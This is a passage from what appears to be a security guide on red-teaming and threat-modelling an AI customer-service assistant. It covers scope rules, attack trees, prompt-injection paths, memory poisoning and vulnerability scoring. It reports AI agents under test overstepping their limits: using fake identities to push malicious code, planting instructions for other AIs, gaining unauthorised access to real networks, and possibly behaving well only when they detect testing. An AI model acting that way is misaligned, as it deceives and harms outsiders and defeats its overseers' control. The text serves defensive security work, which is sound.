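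Both companies credit deeper access for much of this. That is plausible, but neither account compares these testers with a team that had less access or gives the number of failed attacks. The arrangements are also voluntary. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* in September 2026 that the two companies might keep new models from AISI, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

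### Whether a real attacker could do the same

One objection to inside access is that it produces findings no real attacker could reproduce, and OpenAI partly agrees. Real attackers cannot read its monitors' reasoning or have their account bans lifted, and AISI found some failures that would have been much harder to find without that help. According to OpenAI, AISI also concluded that by the end of the work, anyone developing a universal attack would trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban them before they finished. An attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts might avoid a ban for longer.

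The usual argument for giving testers inside access is that it saves time. Testers have a deadline and attackers may not. Without the company's documents, testers spend paid time rediscovering information that the company already has and a patient attacker could learn. Anthropic says its documentation helped testers target valuable areas instead of "searching blindly" for weaknesses.

Secrets also leak. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A customer-service assistant's instructions are far less well guarded. A former employee may remember them, or the assistant might reveal them in a reply. If the assistant is secure only while its instructions stay secret, the company needs to know that.

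This second reply justifies only giving testers knowledge. A leak could give an attacker the design of a filter, but it would not switch the filter off or stop the company from banning accounts. If testers succeed with a protection disabled, that does not show that an outsider could get that far, as with a leg-up in a bank test. The result is still useful because the protection might fail one day.

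A report can distinguish these cases by recording separately how the testers found each weakness and what someone would need to exploit it. The testers establish what is needed by repeating the attack from an ordinary email account with every protection on. Three findings for the assistant might look like this.

| Finding | Access used to find it | Needed to repeat it | Result with all protections on |
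|---|---|---|---|
| An email that lists one damaged parcel as four items gets four refunds | Source code | An email address | Succeeds |
| An email that imitates an internal approval code gets a forbidden refund | The assistant's instructions | An email address and the code's format | Succeeds |
| A disguised instruction makes the model request a forbidden refund | A switch for the email filter | A way past the filter | Fails |

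The company should fix the first immediately, even though the testers needed the source code to notice it. The second is nearly as urgent, because many employees could know the format. The third can wait a little, but it shows that only the filter prevents the refund.

AISI carefully labelled its later tests of models' hacking skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an exercise in which two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI reported that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a router fault had given the models a better starting position than intended. Readers can therefore see why the result does not mean that the same models could take over any well-defended company.

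### When the system under test exceeds its scope

Rules of engagement traditionally restrain human testers, who might otherwise damage a live system or deceive the wrong employee. An AI agent under test can also act outside the agreed scope, as several did in 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test between 25 and 28 July 2026 in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it identified 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

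In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but he refused. Agents also tried to persuade real people to run harmful code and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left accounts and directions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and the one-in-five figure should not be read as a general rate. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

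The test conditions affect how the results should be interpreted. AISI had connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended scope, but agents also exceeded the scope in runs with adequate instructions. AISI cannot say when, or to what extent, the agents distinguished real actions from a fictional exercise. None tried to break out of the isolated machines they ran on, but they had no need to, because they had open internet access.

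No one was monitoring the runs with purpose-built tools. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The testing company Irregular had supplied an environment that was supposed to be sealed but was not. The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet connection. One model recognised that its targets were real and continued, another decided that they must be simulated after all, and a third stopped. OpenAI said that its models had also reached the internet while Irregular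 was testing them. In a separate case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a days-long attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

A clearer instruction might have prevented some of this, but a company should not rely on one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement may come from training, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested, in which case they might not show the same restraint in a setting that looks real.

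### What the scope document must fix

The customer-service assistant can do much less harm than an agent built for hacking, but it still needs limits because it can send email and move money. If the company uses a second agent to write attack emails overnight, that agent needs limits too. The company should settle five matters in the scope document before the first run.

**Network limits.** The test copy should be able to contact only a test mail server, a copy of the internal documents and a dummy payment system. Software outside the model has to enforce this limit. Testers should check the limit by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, because Anthropic's models were able to leave an environment that their prompt described as offline. AISI now requires a specific justification for any internet connection.

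**Test accounts.** The document should list every account that the testers and the agents may use, and nobody should reuse the assistant's live credentials. The agents should not be able to create accounts. Resetting the environment between runs removes anything the previous run left behind, which also makes the success rates easier to interpret.

Every customer record should be invented. Copies of real records with the names removed are a poor substitute, because an address or an order history can still identify someone. If each invented customer has a unique address, the testers can trace a leaked address to its record and to the attack that released it.

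**Stop conditions.** The company has to distinguish a successful attack from an action outside the test. A forbidden refund to a dummy account is the result testers want, so they should record it and continue. An attempt to contact a real address should end the run. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a classifier that Anthropic built after its own incidents to stop such runs. When a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its environment, or unexpectedly obtains an internet connection, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The document should name the person to alert and a deputy, especially if the tests run at night.

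**Monitoring.** A person, or a program that can alert one, must watch the runs as they happen. The company should store the logs where the agents cannot alter them and keep the exact version of the system it tested, because investigators will need both if something goes wrong. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The company could not offer the training data of a rented model, but it could let an investigator rerun the assistant.

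The testers should also confirm that each task can be solved within the rules, as AISI now does, because an agent may otherwise look for a solution that breaks them.

These limits make a test less realistic. If an assistant can reach only a test mail server, testers cannot see what it would do with a link to a malicious website. They can restore some realism by building a fake website inside the closed network, and they should state in their report what they left out. AISI accepted a larger loss when it suspended its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. About two months later, on 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of its evaluation work could resume, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

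## What an integrated system can reach and do

A company needs to know everything its assistant can contact, both to isolate a test copy and to decide which attacks are worth trying. Testers record this information in a map of who can supply text to the model, what the model can do in response and what harm could follow.

### Starting from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that testers start with the impacts an attack on the assistant could have, rather than trying each attack in a catalogue. Microsoft's red team first decides which impacts would matter in the real world, then works backwards to the ways somebody could cause them. The advice comes from more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

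The team anticipates impacts by considering what the system can do and where people use it. The customer-service assistant can send email and move money, and it deals with strangers who expect it to discuss private orders. The obvious impacts are disclosing one customer's details to someone else and paying refunds the company does not owe. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* adds that a team should estimate the value of such assets before the engagement begins.

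Knowing what a system can do also helps testers decide which tests to leave out. The Microsoft team calls a small model that cannot read base64 "capability constrained" and thinks testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste resources.

Testers should apply this advice carefully in 2026, because the operations ran to October 2024 and models have become more capable since then. Small models may now be able to read encodings that they could not read before. A team can check this in a minute by sending a harmless encoded sentence and asking for a translation. It should test the whole assistant, because a weak model might decode the text with a tool that runs code.

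For each attack, the Microsoft team records how it was carried out at three levels. The tactic is the stage of the attack, the technique is the method, and the procedure is the exact series of steps. In the parcel email example, the actor is a stranger and the impact is the leak of a customer's address. The tactic is getting data out, the technique is indirect prompt injection, and the procedure is the email itself with instructions for repeating the test. The first weakness is that the model followed instructions in text it should have treated as data, and the second is that its account could read a record unrelated to the sender. The company can correct only the second with ordinary software.

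The same record can describe an accident. If two customers share a name, one might ask an innocent question and receive the other's address.

### Mapping the assistant

Testers first list who can write to each input. For the assistant, they have to list strangers as possible writers of the internal documents, because employees may save emails from strangers there.

The list should separate formats as well as sources. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when they placed the instructions over a picture. If the assistant starts to read photographs of damaged parcels, those photographs need their own entry, even though they arrive in the same emails.

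Next, the testers list what the assistant can read, change and contact, and whose permissions it uses. The example company has given the assistant the following connections.

| Connection | What the assistant can do | Whose permission it uses | Limit enforced outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Read internal documents | The assistant's own account | It cannot edit them |
| Customer records | Look up any customer | The assistant's own account | It cannot edit them |
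| Reply tool | Send any text to whoever wrote | The company's customer-service address | None on the content |
| Refund tool | Pay money | The company's payment account | $200 for each refund |

The person who sent the email has none of these permissions, but if he controls the model's behaviour, he can use accounts that the company would never have given him.

A permission can also be broader than the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and price may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. Testers should write down the task beside each permission so that they can recognise actions the company does not allow, even when the software does.

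They can now draw how data moves. In this sketch, a double bar marks a trust boundary.

```
anyone                  -> inbox             || -> prompt
employees               -> documents         || -> prompt
employees and customers -> customer records  || -> prompt

prompt -> model || -> search and lookup -> documents and records
          model || -> reply tool        -> whoever wrote
          model || -> refund tool       -> payment system
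```

Searches and customer lookups are also commands, because the model chooses what to search for and which customer to look up. They determine which private information enters the prompt, though they look harmless because they change nothing.

Finally, the testers trace each attack path from an input to a harmful result. They should include a path even if the model would probably refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input must assume that the model could produce any output and will reveal any private information in the input. On that assumption, any input could trigger any tool.

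| Input | Who can write to it | Possible harm through a reply | Possible harm through a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone | A stranger receives another customer's record | A fraudster gets a refund that the rules forbid |
| Internal documents | Employees, and strangers whose emails they save | Customers receive a link to a fake payment page | The assistant pays out under a false refund rule |
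| Customer records | Employees, and customers for their own details | An instruction in an address field brings private data into a later reply | An instruction in an address field triggers a refund when the customer next writes |

These are the six routes counted earlier. The table shows where harm is possible, not where it is likely.

OpenAI offers three measures for comparing such maps. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the controls take effect. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent can produce before an independent decision is required.

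The refund tool limits each payment to $200 but does not limit the total, so the maximum completed effect can be much larger. If 50 fraudulent emails succeed overnight and nobody checks the payments until morning, the company loses $10,000. For customer data, a single reply is enough to do lasting harm, because the company cannot take back an address once a stranger has read it. Having an employee approve replies would help, but OpenAI points out that approval at that stage does not undo the reading of sensitive records or prevent them from leaving by another permitted path.

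### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

The sketch above is a simple data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) lists what such a diagram should contain: processes, which act on data; data stores, which hold it; external entities, such as customers; and the flows between them. According to the University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), Microsoft made threat modelling a core part of its effort to overcome early security problems, so that programmers could see the threats to a product while still designing it.

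With the diagram finished, the designers consider six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. The definitions here follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*.

| Threat | Meaning | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fraudster forges a customer's email address |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | An employee secretly rewrites the refund rules |
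| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | A customer denies requesting a refund, and the logs do not link the payment to an email |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Someone sends thousands of long emails, and real customers get no answer |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A stranger's email controls the refund tool |

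A tester applies the list to each element in turn. The assistant has seven main parts, so there are 42 questions to answer before considering the connections between them. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* gives examples of such questions, including what happens if the user profile database becomes unavailable. The tester can usefully ask the same about the assistant's customer records, including whether the model declines the refund or guesses if the lookup fails.

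The list is meant to help people who are not security specialists. Microsoft used to ask trainees to brainstorm threats from a diagram and found they did much better with some structure.

STRIDE fits indirect prompt injection poorly. A customer is allowed to send an email, so nobody has tampered with anything when a malicious one arrives. The threat appears only in its effects, as information disclosure or elevation of privilege, and a tester who examines only the inbox could easily miss it. OpenAI recommends STRIDE alongside MITRE's catalogues and adds its own list, with separate entries for prompt injection, poisoned memory, tool misuse and runaway execution, in which an agent keeps repeating an action.

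### An attack tree for stolen records

Testers using STRIDE examine a system part by part, which can leave them with dozens of unrelated concerns. An attack tree organises the possibilities around one attacker goal. Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts that goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath, then treats each of those as a smaller goal and breaks it down in the same way. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, reports that all the methods descended from the original threat trees also start with a feared event at the root.

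An attacker needs to achieve only one of the alternatives under an OR node, but must achieve everything under an AND node. In Schneier's example of a locked safe, a thief who hopes to overhear the combination has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

The root of the following tree is "customer records leave the company". Each dollar figure is an invented estimate of what an attacker would spend on that step to obtain one record.

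- Customer records leave the company (OR): $400
  - The assistant sends a record to a stranger (AND): $501
    - The stranger's text reaches the model (OR): $1
      - He writes an email: $1
      - He writes a delivery address into a customer account: $20
      - He gets an employee to save his email as a document: $50
    - The text makes the model look up another customer and copy the record into a reply: $500
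    - The reply goes to an address he can read: $0
  - An employee gives a record to a stranger (OR): $400
    - He deceives the employee by phone: $400
    - He pays a bribe: $5,000
  - A stranger opens the database himself (AND): $3,000
    - He steals a password: $2,000
    - He gets onto the company's network: $1,000

An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. The cheapest attack here is a phone call, at $400. If staff training raises the cost of a successful deception to $2,000, the attacker will switch to the assistant, which costs $501, so the training makes the theft only $101 more expensive. The same happens in Schneier's safe example, where raising the cost of bribing the owner from $20,000 to $80,000 raises the cost of the cheapest attack without special equipment to only $60,000, because the thief will switch to another method.

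The cheapest attack can depend on how the goal is worded. If the attacker wants 1,000 records instead of one, a thousand phone calls would cost $400,000. The stolen password still costs $3,000, because it opens the whole database. The attack through the assistant costs $500 to develop and $1 per email, or $1,500 in total, if the same text keeps working and nobody notices. The assistant is now the cheapest route, though it was not for a single record. A company that drew only the tree for one record might conclude that its new software had made little difference.

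Schneier found that attack trees often reveal weaknesses outside the parts people worry about. Users of PGP, an email encryption program, argued about key length, although an attacker could more easily record what they typed. Testers of an AI product could make a similar mistake by concentrating on clever prompts when an attacker could get addresses from the support line.

A tree also has gaps, because somebody has to think of every branch. Schneier suggests giving the tree to another person to extend and repeating this, possibly for several months. A ten-day audit is too short for that, but a company can keep the tree and add to it after each assessment. It could also reuse the branch about deceiving employees in trees for its other products.

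### STPA-Sec

The tree contains only attacks, so it leaves out the customer who accidentally receives the address of someone with the same name. STPA-Sec includes such cases because it starts from losses the organisation considers unacceptable. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for preventing accidents.

An analyst begins by naming the losses, such as exposing customers' private data or paying money the company does not owe. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. For the assistant, one hazard is that a reply contains personal details before the user's identity has been verified.

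The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For example, the company sets the refund rules, the model orders a refund, and the refund tool reports whether the payment went through. For each command, the analyst considers what would happen if the controller gave it when it should not, failed to give it when it should, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped it too early or too late. Stopping at the wrong time matters little for a single refund, because it applies to commands that continue for a while.

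Suppose the payment system is slow. The refund tool pays a customer but reports a timeout, so the model tries again. The customer receives two refunds, even though retrying was reasonable given the reported timeout and the tool enforced its limit both times. No attacker was involved, but a fraudster who noticed the fault could start requesting refunds at busy times.

A security analyst would then ask how somebody could deliberately cause each dangerous command, for example by forging the information the controller relies on. The approach is good at finding failures that arise from how sound components interact. It takes more effort than drawing one tree, and it depends on the company naming the right losses at the start. If nobody lists refusing valid refunds as a loss, the analysts will probably overlook customers who write poor English.

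A reasonable compromise for an assistant of this size would be a data-flow diagram, one tree for each of the two main impacts, and an hour on the refund command.

### Two quick screens

Some companies have dozens of AI products and cannot draw trees for all of them. They can use two simple rules to identify combinations of abilities that deserve attention first.

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining in one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hidden instruction, collect private information and send it to the attacker. It can send the information by email, or put it in the web address of an image it loads or a link it offers the user.

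The customer-service assistant has all three parts of the trifecta, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up customer records and sends replies. Willison recommends removing one of the three, and he thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict. OpenAI restricted it in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests.

That remedy does not suit the assistant, because it has to answer strangers, and any of them may be the attacker. The company would do better to restrict the private data. The lookup could return only the record that matches the sender's email address, and the reply tool could send only to the address on that record. A fraudster who forged a customer's address would then get nothing, because the reply would go to the real customer. The company would also have to keep private information out of the internal documents.

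But a fraudster could still get this safer assistant to pay him $200. The attack uses untrusted content and the refund tool, and no private data leaves the company. Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft and that agents with tools face other, sometimes worse, risks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of them. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

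- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes issuing a refund, so the rule covers the fraud that the trifecta misses. An agent that needs all three properties should not act alone. Meta wants a human to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable way to check them.

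Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and changes things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, not only private ones, so an agent without B could change only things that do not matter much. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's definition, the assistant's payment system counts as B even if the company disconnects the customer records.

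The assistant has all three properties and would need an employee's approval for its refunds and replies. Suppose the company builds a separate refund assistant that reads only requests and documents written by employees. It has B and C but not A, so it satisfies the rule. The resentful employee from the earlier threat model could still change the refund rules in a document so that the assistant pays his friends. The assistant could also misread a rule. Meta says that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements other security principles.

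Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Willison reports a study published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding tool and each received one clearly dangerous request for permission. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer would have blocked 89%. The company was promoting that reviewer, and approving commands on a computer differs from approving refunds. Still, an employee who approves 200 ordinary refunds in a morning could easily approve a fraudulent one, so a security assessment should include the approval step.

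The strongest argument against relying on either screen is that models may now resist injection well enough to need fewer restrictions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its coding tool in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its recent models. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to fail together, the earlier formula should use the 72 scenarios rather than the 720 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep dangerous tools and data out of an agent's reach. That is the safer choice for a company with a different product and a different model.

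### Where the map can be wrong

The company's documents describe the permissions it meant to give the assistant, which may also have others. Willison has collected cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a limit existed but did not work. Salesforce allowed its agent to load images only from trusted sites, but the domain of one trusted site had expired, and researchers registered it. A Google coding tool refused to open protected files, so the model read them through the command line. Anthropic restricted an agent to a short list of websites, but one of them let anybody with an account receive uploaded files.

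Reading the configuration more carefully might not have revealed these faults, because each rule looked sensible by itself. Testers should log in with the assistant's own credentials and try actions that the map rules out. They might find that the account for customer records can export the whole database, even though the assistant looks up one customer at a time.

Assessors should also test whether data can leak before anyone approves an action. In another of Willison's cases, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and opening the message could load an external image and leak data. If the assistant's drafts can contain images, an employee might leak a customer's address by opening a draft to check it.

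A tool can call other tools that the map of the assistant leaves out. The map may stop at the refund tool, for example, but that tool may notify a payment company, which emails the customer and copies a note into the customer's record. If the assistant reads that record, an attacker who can influence the note has another way to get text into the prompt. Testers need to follow each action until it triggers no others or reaches a system they cannot inspect, and mark that point on the map.

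Tools can also change after the testers have listed them. Many products connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that makes tools easy to add. OpenAI warns that a connection that can only read data may gain write access after an update. It recommends blocking new actions until someone reviews them, and testing tools in combination as well as alone. Even a single connector can have abilities that are dangerous together. According to Willison, GitHub's connector could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code and publish the result.

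An attacker can use one agent to compromise a system far removed from it. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) relays Adnan Khan's account of an attack on Cline, a coding tool. The attacker put an instruction in the title of an issue on Cline's GitHub page, which an agent read to sort incoming reports, and this led to the compromise of Cline's production releases. The agent would have looked unimportant on a map that described only its job.

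The assistant in the example has no memory between conversations. If the company lets it keep notes about customers, those notes become both a new input and a new output. The system then has four inputs and three outputs instead of three and two, so there are 12 routes to examine instead of six.

A screen that checks one session at a time can also miss attacks carried through notes. In one session, the assistant has no access to customer records, but it reads a stranger's email and saves a note. In another, it reads the note, opens the records and replies to a trusted customer. If the company regards its own notes as trustworthy, neither session appears to have all three of Meta's properties, yet the stranger's instruction has reached a session with access to the records. The company should store the source of each note and treat anything derived from a stranger's email as the stranger's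 words. Testers should plant an instruction in one session and look for its effects in later ones, including sessions with other customers.

When agents pass work to one another, testers have to draw them all on one map and trace text back to its original source. Suppose one agent reads outside email and writes a summary, and another reads the summary and issues refunds. A map of the refund agent alone shows a single input, from a trusted agent. That map is wrong if the first agent copies an attacker's instruction from an email into the summary, because the instruction then reaches the refund agent.

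The company can make the handover safer by limiting it to an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary software can check the order number and amount against the customer's purchases, and an attacker has no field in which to write free text. The first agent might still choose the wrong reason, so some attacks remain possible.

Handovers also make it harder to stop an attack. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave another service with a valid login token, while cancelling the login does not stop work already under way. The testers should therefore shut down the email agent in the middle of a fraudulent request and see whether the refund still goes through.

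## Ranking the tests

The map of what the assistant can reach, and the attack trees built on it, will usually yield more tests than the testers have time to run, so they have to choose. Security teams already use several systems to rank vulnerabilities, but those systems are for known flaws, and testers have to choose their tests before they have found any.

### Before the work and after it

Before an assessment, nobody knows whether the assistant has a particular flaw. To decide how to spend the testers' days, the company has to estimate the chance that a test will find the flaw, the loss if the flaw stayed in place, and the time the test would take. After the assessment, to decide which flaws to repair first, it needs to know how much harm each one could do, how easily an attacker could use it, and how soon somebody might.

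The order in which engineers should repair flaws can be very different from the order in which testers should look for them. Suppose a scanner reports within a minute that the refund tool uses a library with a serious published flaw. That repair belongs near the top of the engineers' list, but the testers never needed to set aside a day to find the flaw. A search for a way to export the whole customer database may deserve three days, even though it will probably find no flaw to score.

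### CVSS measures severity

The best-known scoring system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US nonprofit FIRST maintains. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets out the current version.

An analyst must fill in 11 base metrics. Five describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: how close the attacker has to be, whether he must defeat a defence, whether success depends on conditions he does not control, what privileges he needs, and whether another person has to do something. The other six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, three for the vulnerable system and three for any other systems affected. The resulting score runs from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 rated High and 9.0 or above rated Critical.

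The software supplier normally provides the base score, assuming a reasonable worst case. Customers can then adjust the score for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw ("threat" metrics) and for their own defences and priorities ("environmental" metrics). FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw that lets a remote attacker take over a device, with a base score of 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and adding a system that blocks known attacks lowers it to 7.7.

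To set the scores, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups of similar severity, had experts compare the groups, and used the comparisons to put them in order. It then spread the ordered groups over the scores available in each band. An 8 is therefore more severe than a 4, but not necessarily twice as severe.

CVSS suits the assistant's refund tool better than it suits the model. By design, its attack complexity metric excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. An analyst can record that an attack works only under certain conditions, but the metric for this has just two values. An email that succeeds one time in three could therefore receive the same score as one that succeeds one time in 300, though the company should treat them very differently.

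CVSS is meant to give suppliers and customers a common description of how severe a flaw is. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The score leaves out the money a breach would cost and the number of customers affected.

### SSVC produces a decision

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision about when to act. It comes from CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates responses to newly discovered vulnerabilities. According to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, the priority depends on who is deciding, because a software supplier and a company that runs the software face different risks from the same flaw.

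A company that runs the software answers four questions, as CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* describes:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is a method publicly known?
- How exposed is the system to outsiders?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
- How badly could it affect people's safety or the organisation's essential work?

A table then converts the answers into one of four decisions: defer, fix at the next scheduled maintenance, fix sooner than usual, or stop other work and fix it now. The current table, version 1.0.0, has 72 combinations of answers. Only three lead to "now", and all three involve a flaw that attackers are already using against an openly exposed system.

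Suppose the testers find an email that makes the assistant reveal another customer's address. The method is publicly known, anyone can write to the inbox, and an attacker could automate the emails. If the company judges the effect on its essential work and on people's safety to be low, the priority in the table is to fix the flaw at the next scheduled maintenance. Once attackers start using the method, the priority rises to fixing it sooner than usual. A company that wants to treat leaked addresses as more urgent can change the table, since CERT/CC expects teams that accept different levels of risk to give the same flaw different priorities.

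CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, has its own version with five questions, including how widely essential services use the affected product and how the flaw could harm public well-being. The stated goal of CISA's guide is to help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

SSVC's table for companies is designed mainly for scheduling patches, but no patch exists for a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. CERT/CC says that when no repair exists, the company can shut down a service, add a control or accept the risk, and that an effective control may lower the priority of further action. For the assistant, the control might be a rule that limits which records the lookup can return.

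### AIVSS adds the agent's abilities

OWASP has developed AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current draft to 19 March 2026. AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do, on the theory that the same flaw is more dangerous in a system that can act by itself.

The assessor scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They are its autonomy, its tools, its dependence on ordinary language for instructions, its use of context, its unpredictability, how hard its decisions are to trace, its memory, its ability to change identity, its links to other agents and its ability to modify itself. If *C* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of the ten features, then

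uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

*T* depends on whether an attack exists. It is 1 if attackers are using one, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated one and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* depends on the defences. It is 1 if they are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and validated.

Suppose the assistant's address leak has a CVSS score of 7.0. The assistant might score 1 each for autonomy, language and unpredictability, 0.5 each for tools, context and traceability, and 0 for the rest, so *F* is 4.5. The uplift is 3 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.3, and the final score is 8.3, which is High.

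Now suppose an employee has to approve everything the assistant does. Autonomy falls to 0, but the score falls only to 8.0, which leaves the flaw in the same band. If the assessor also counts the approval step as a partial defence, the score falls to 6.7, which moves the flaw down one band to Medium. The band can therefore depend on whether the assessor counts a single safeguard once or twice.

AIVSS is still useful for deciding what to repair. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of patching the underlying flaw. Its example is a flaw that scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. For the assistant, the breakdown highlights what the assistant is allowed to do without approval, and the company can change those permissions.

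### Objections to scores and risk matrices

CVSS and AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they show which of two flaws is worse but not by how much. OWASP therefore advises assessors not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. But it also says that the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 matters, because they fall in different bands. A 7.0 and an 8.9 share a band, so the ranking depends mostly on where the boundaries fall.

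AIVSS also breaks its own rule in a sense. Its formula subtracts, multiplies and adds CVSS scores, which FIRST produced by ranking groups of vulnerabilities and spreading them along a scale. Arithmetic on such scores can reverse the order of two vulnerabilities for no good reason. OWASP presents the reordering as a benefit because an agent's abilities should change the order. It also describes the 0.67 for strong defences as provisional until companies report how well defences work. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the formula orders vulnerabilities correctly.

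Risk matrices have a similar problem. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood bands along one side, harm bands along the other, and a rating in each square. Suppose "medium" likelihood means a chance between one third and two thirds, and "medium" harm means a loss between $10,000 and $100,000. The expected loss (chance multiplied by loss) can then vary twentyfold within the square where both are medium.

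A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 30% chance of losing $90,000 has an expected loss of $27,000, and the matrix rates it low for likelihood and medium for harm. A 35% chance of losing $12,000 has an expected loss of $4,200, but it ranks higher because the matrix rates it medium for both.

Many complaints about CVSS concern how people use it. *Prioritizing patching*, from the security company Sophos, separates faults in the concept from faults in how organisations use it, and points out that the system is free and keeps improving. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that base scores measure severity and not risk, so a company that sorts its repairs by base score alone is not following the guide.

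A high CVSS score may reflect missing information rather than danger, because the defaults assume the worst. If nobody enters a threat metric, the calculation assumes that attackers have a working exploit, yet FIRST estimates that 3 to 5 percent of published vulnerabilities have known exploits. When a supplier announces a flaw without any details, NVD rates it 10.0.

A better defence of rough scales is that numerical estimates are also guesswork. A team that cannot tell a 30% chance from a 50% chance may be more honest writing "medium" than "0.4". Scales are also quick to use, which matters to a company with hundreds of flaws to sort. A non-specialist can follow an SSVC decision from the four answers to the result.

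That defence is largely right for repairs, but it fails for tests because the planner has to weigh each test against the days it would take. Dividing a score of 8.3 by four days gives a meaningless number, while dividing an expected loss of $20,000 by four days gives $5,000 per day of testing. Guesses in dollars are no more accurate than labels, but testers can change them and see whether the plan changes.

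### A worked example

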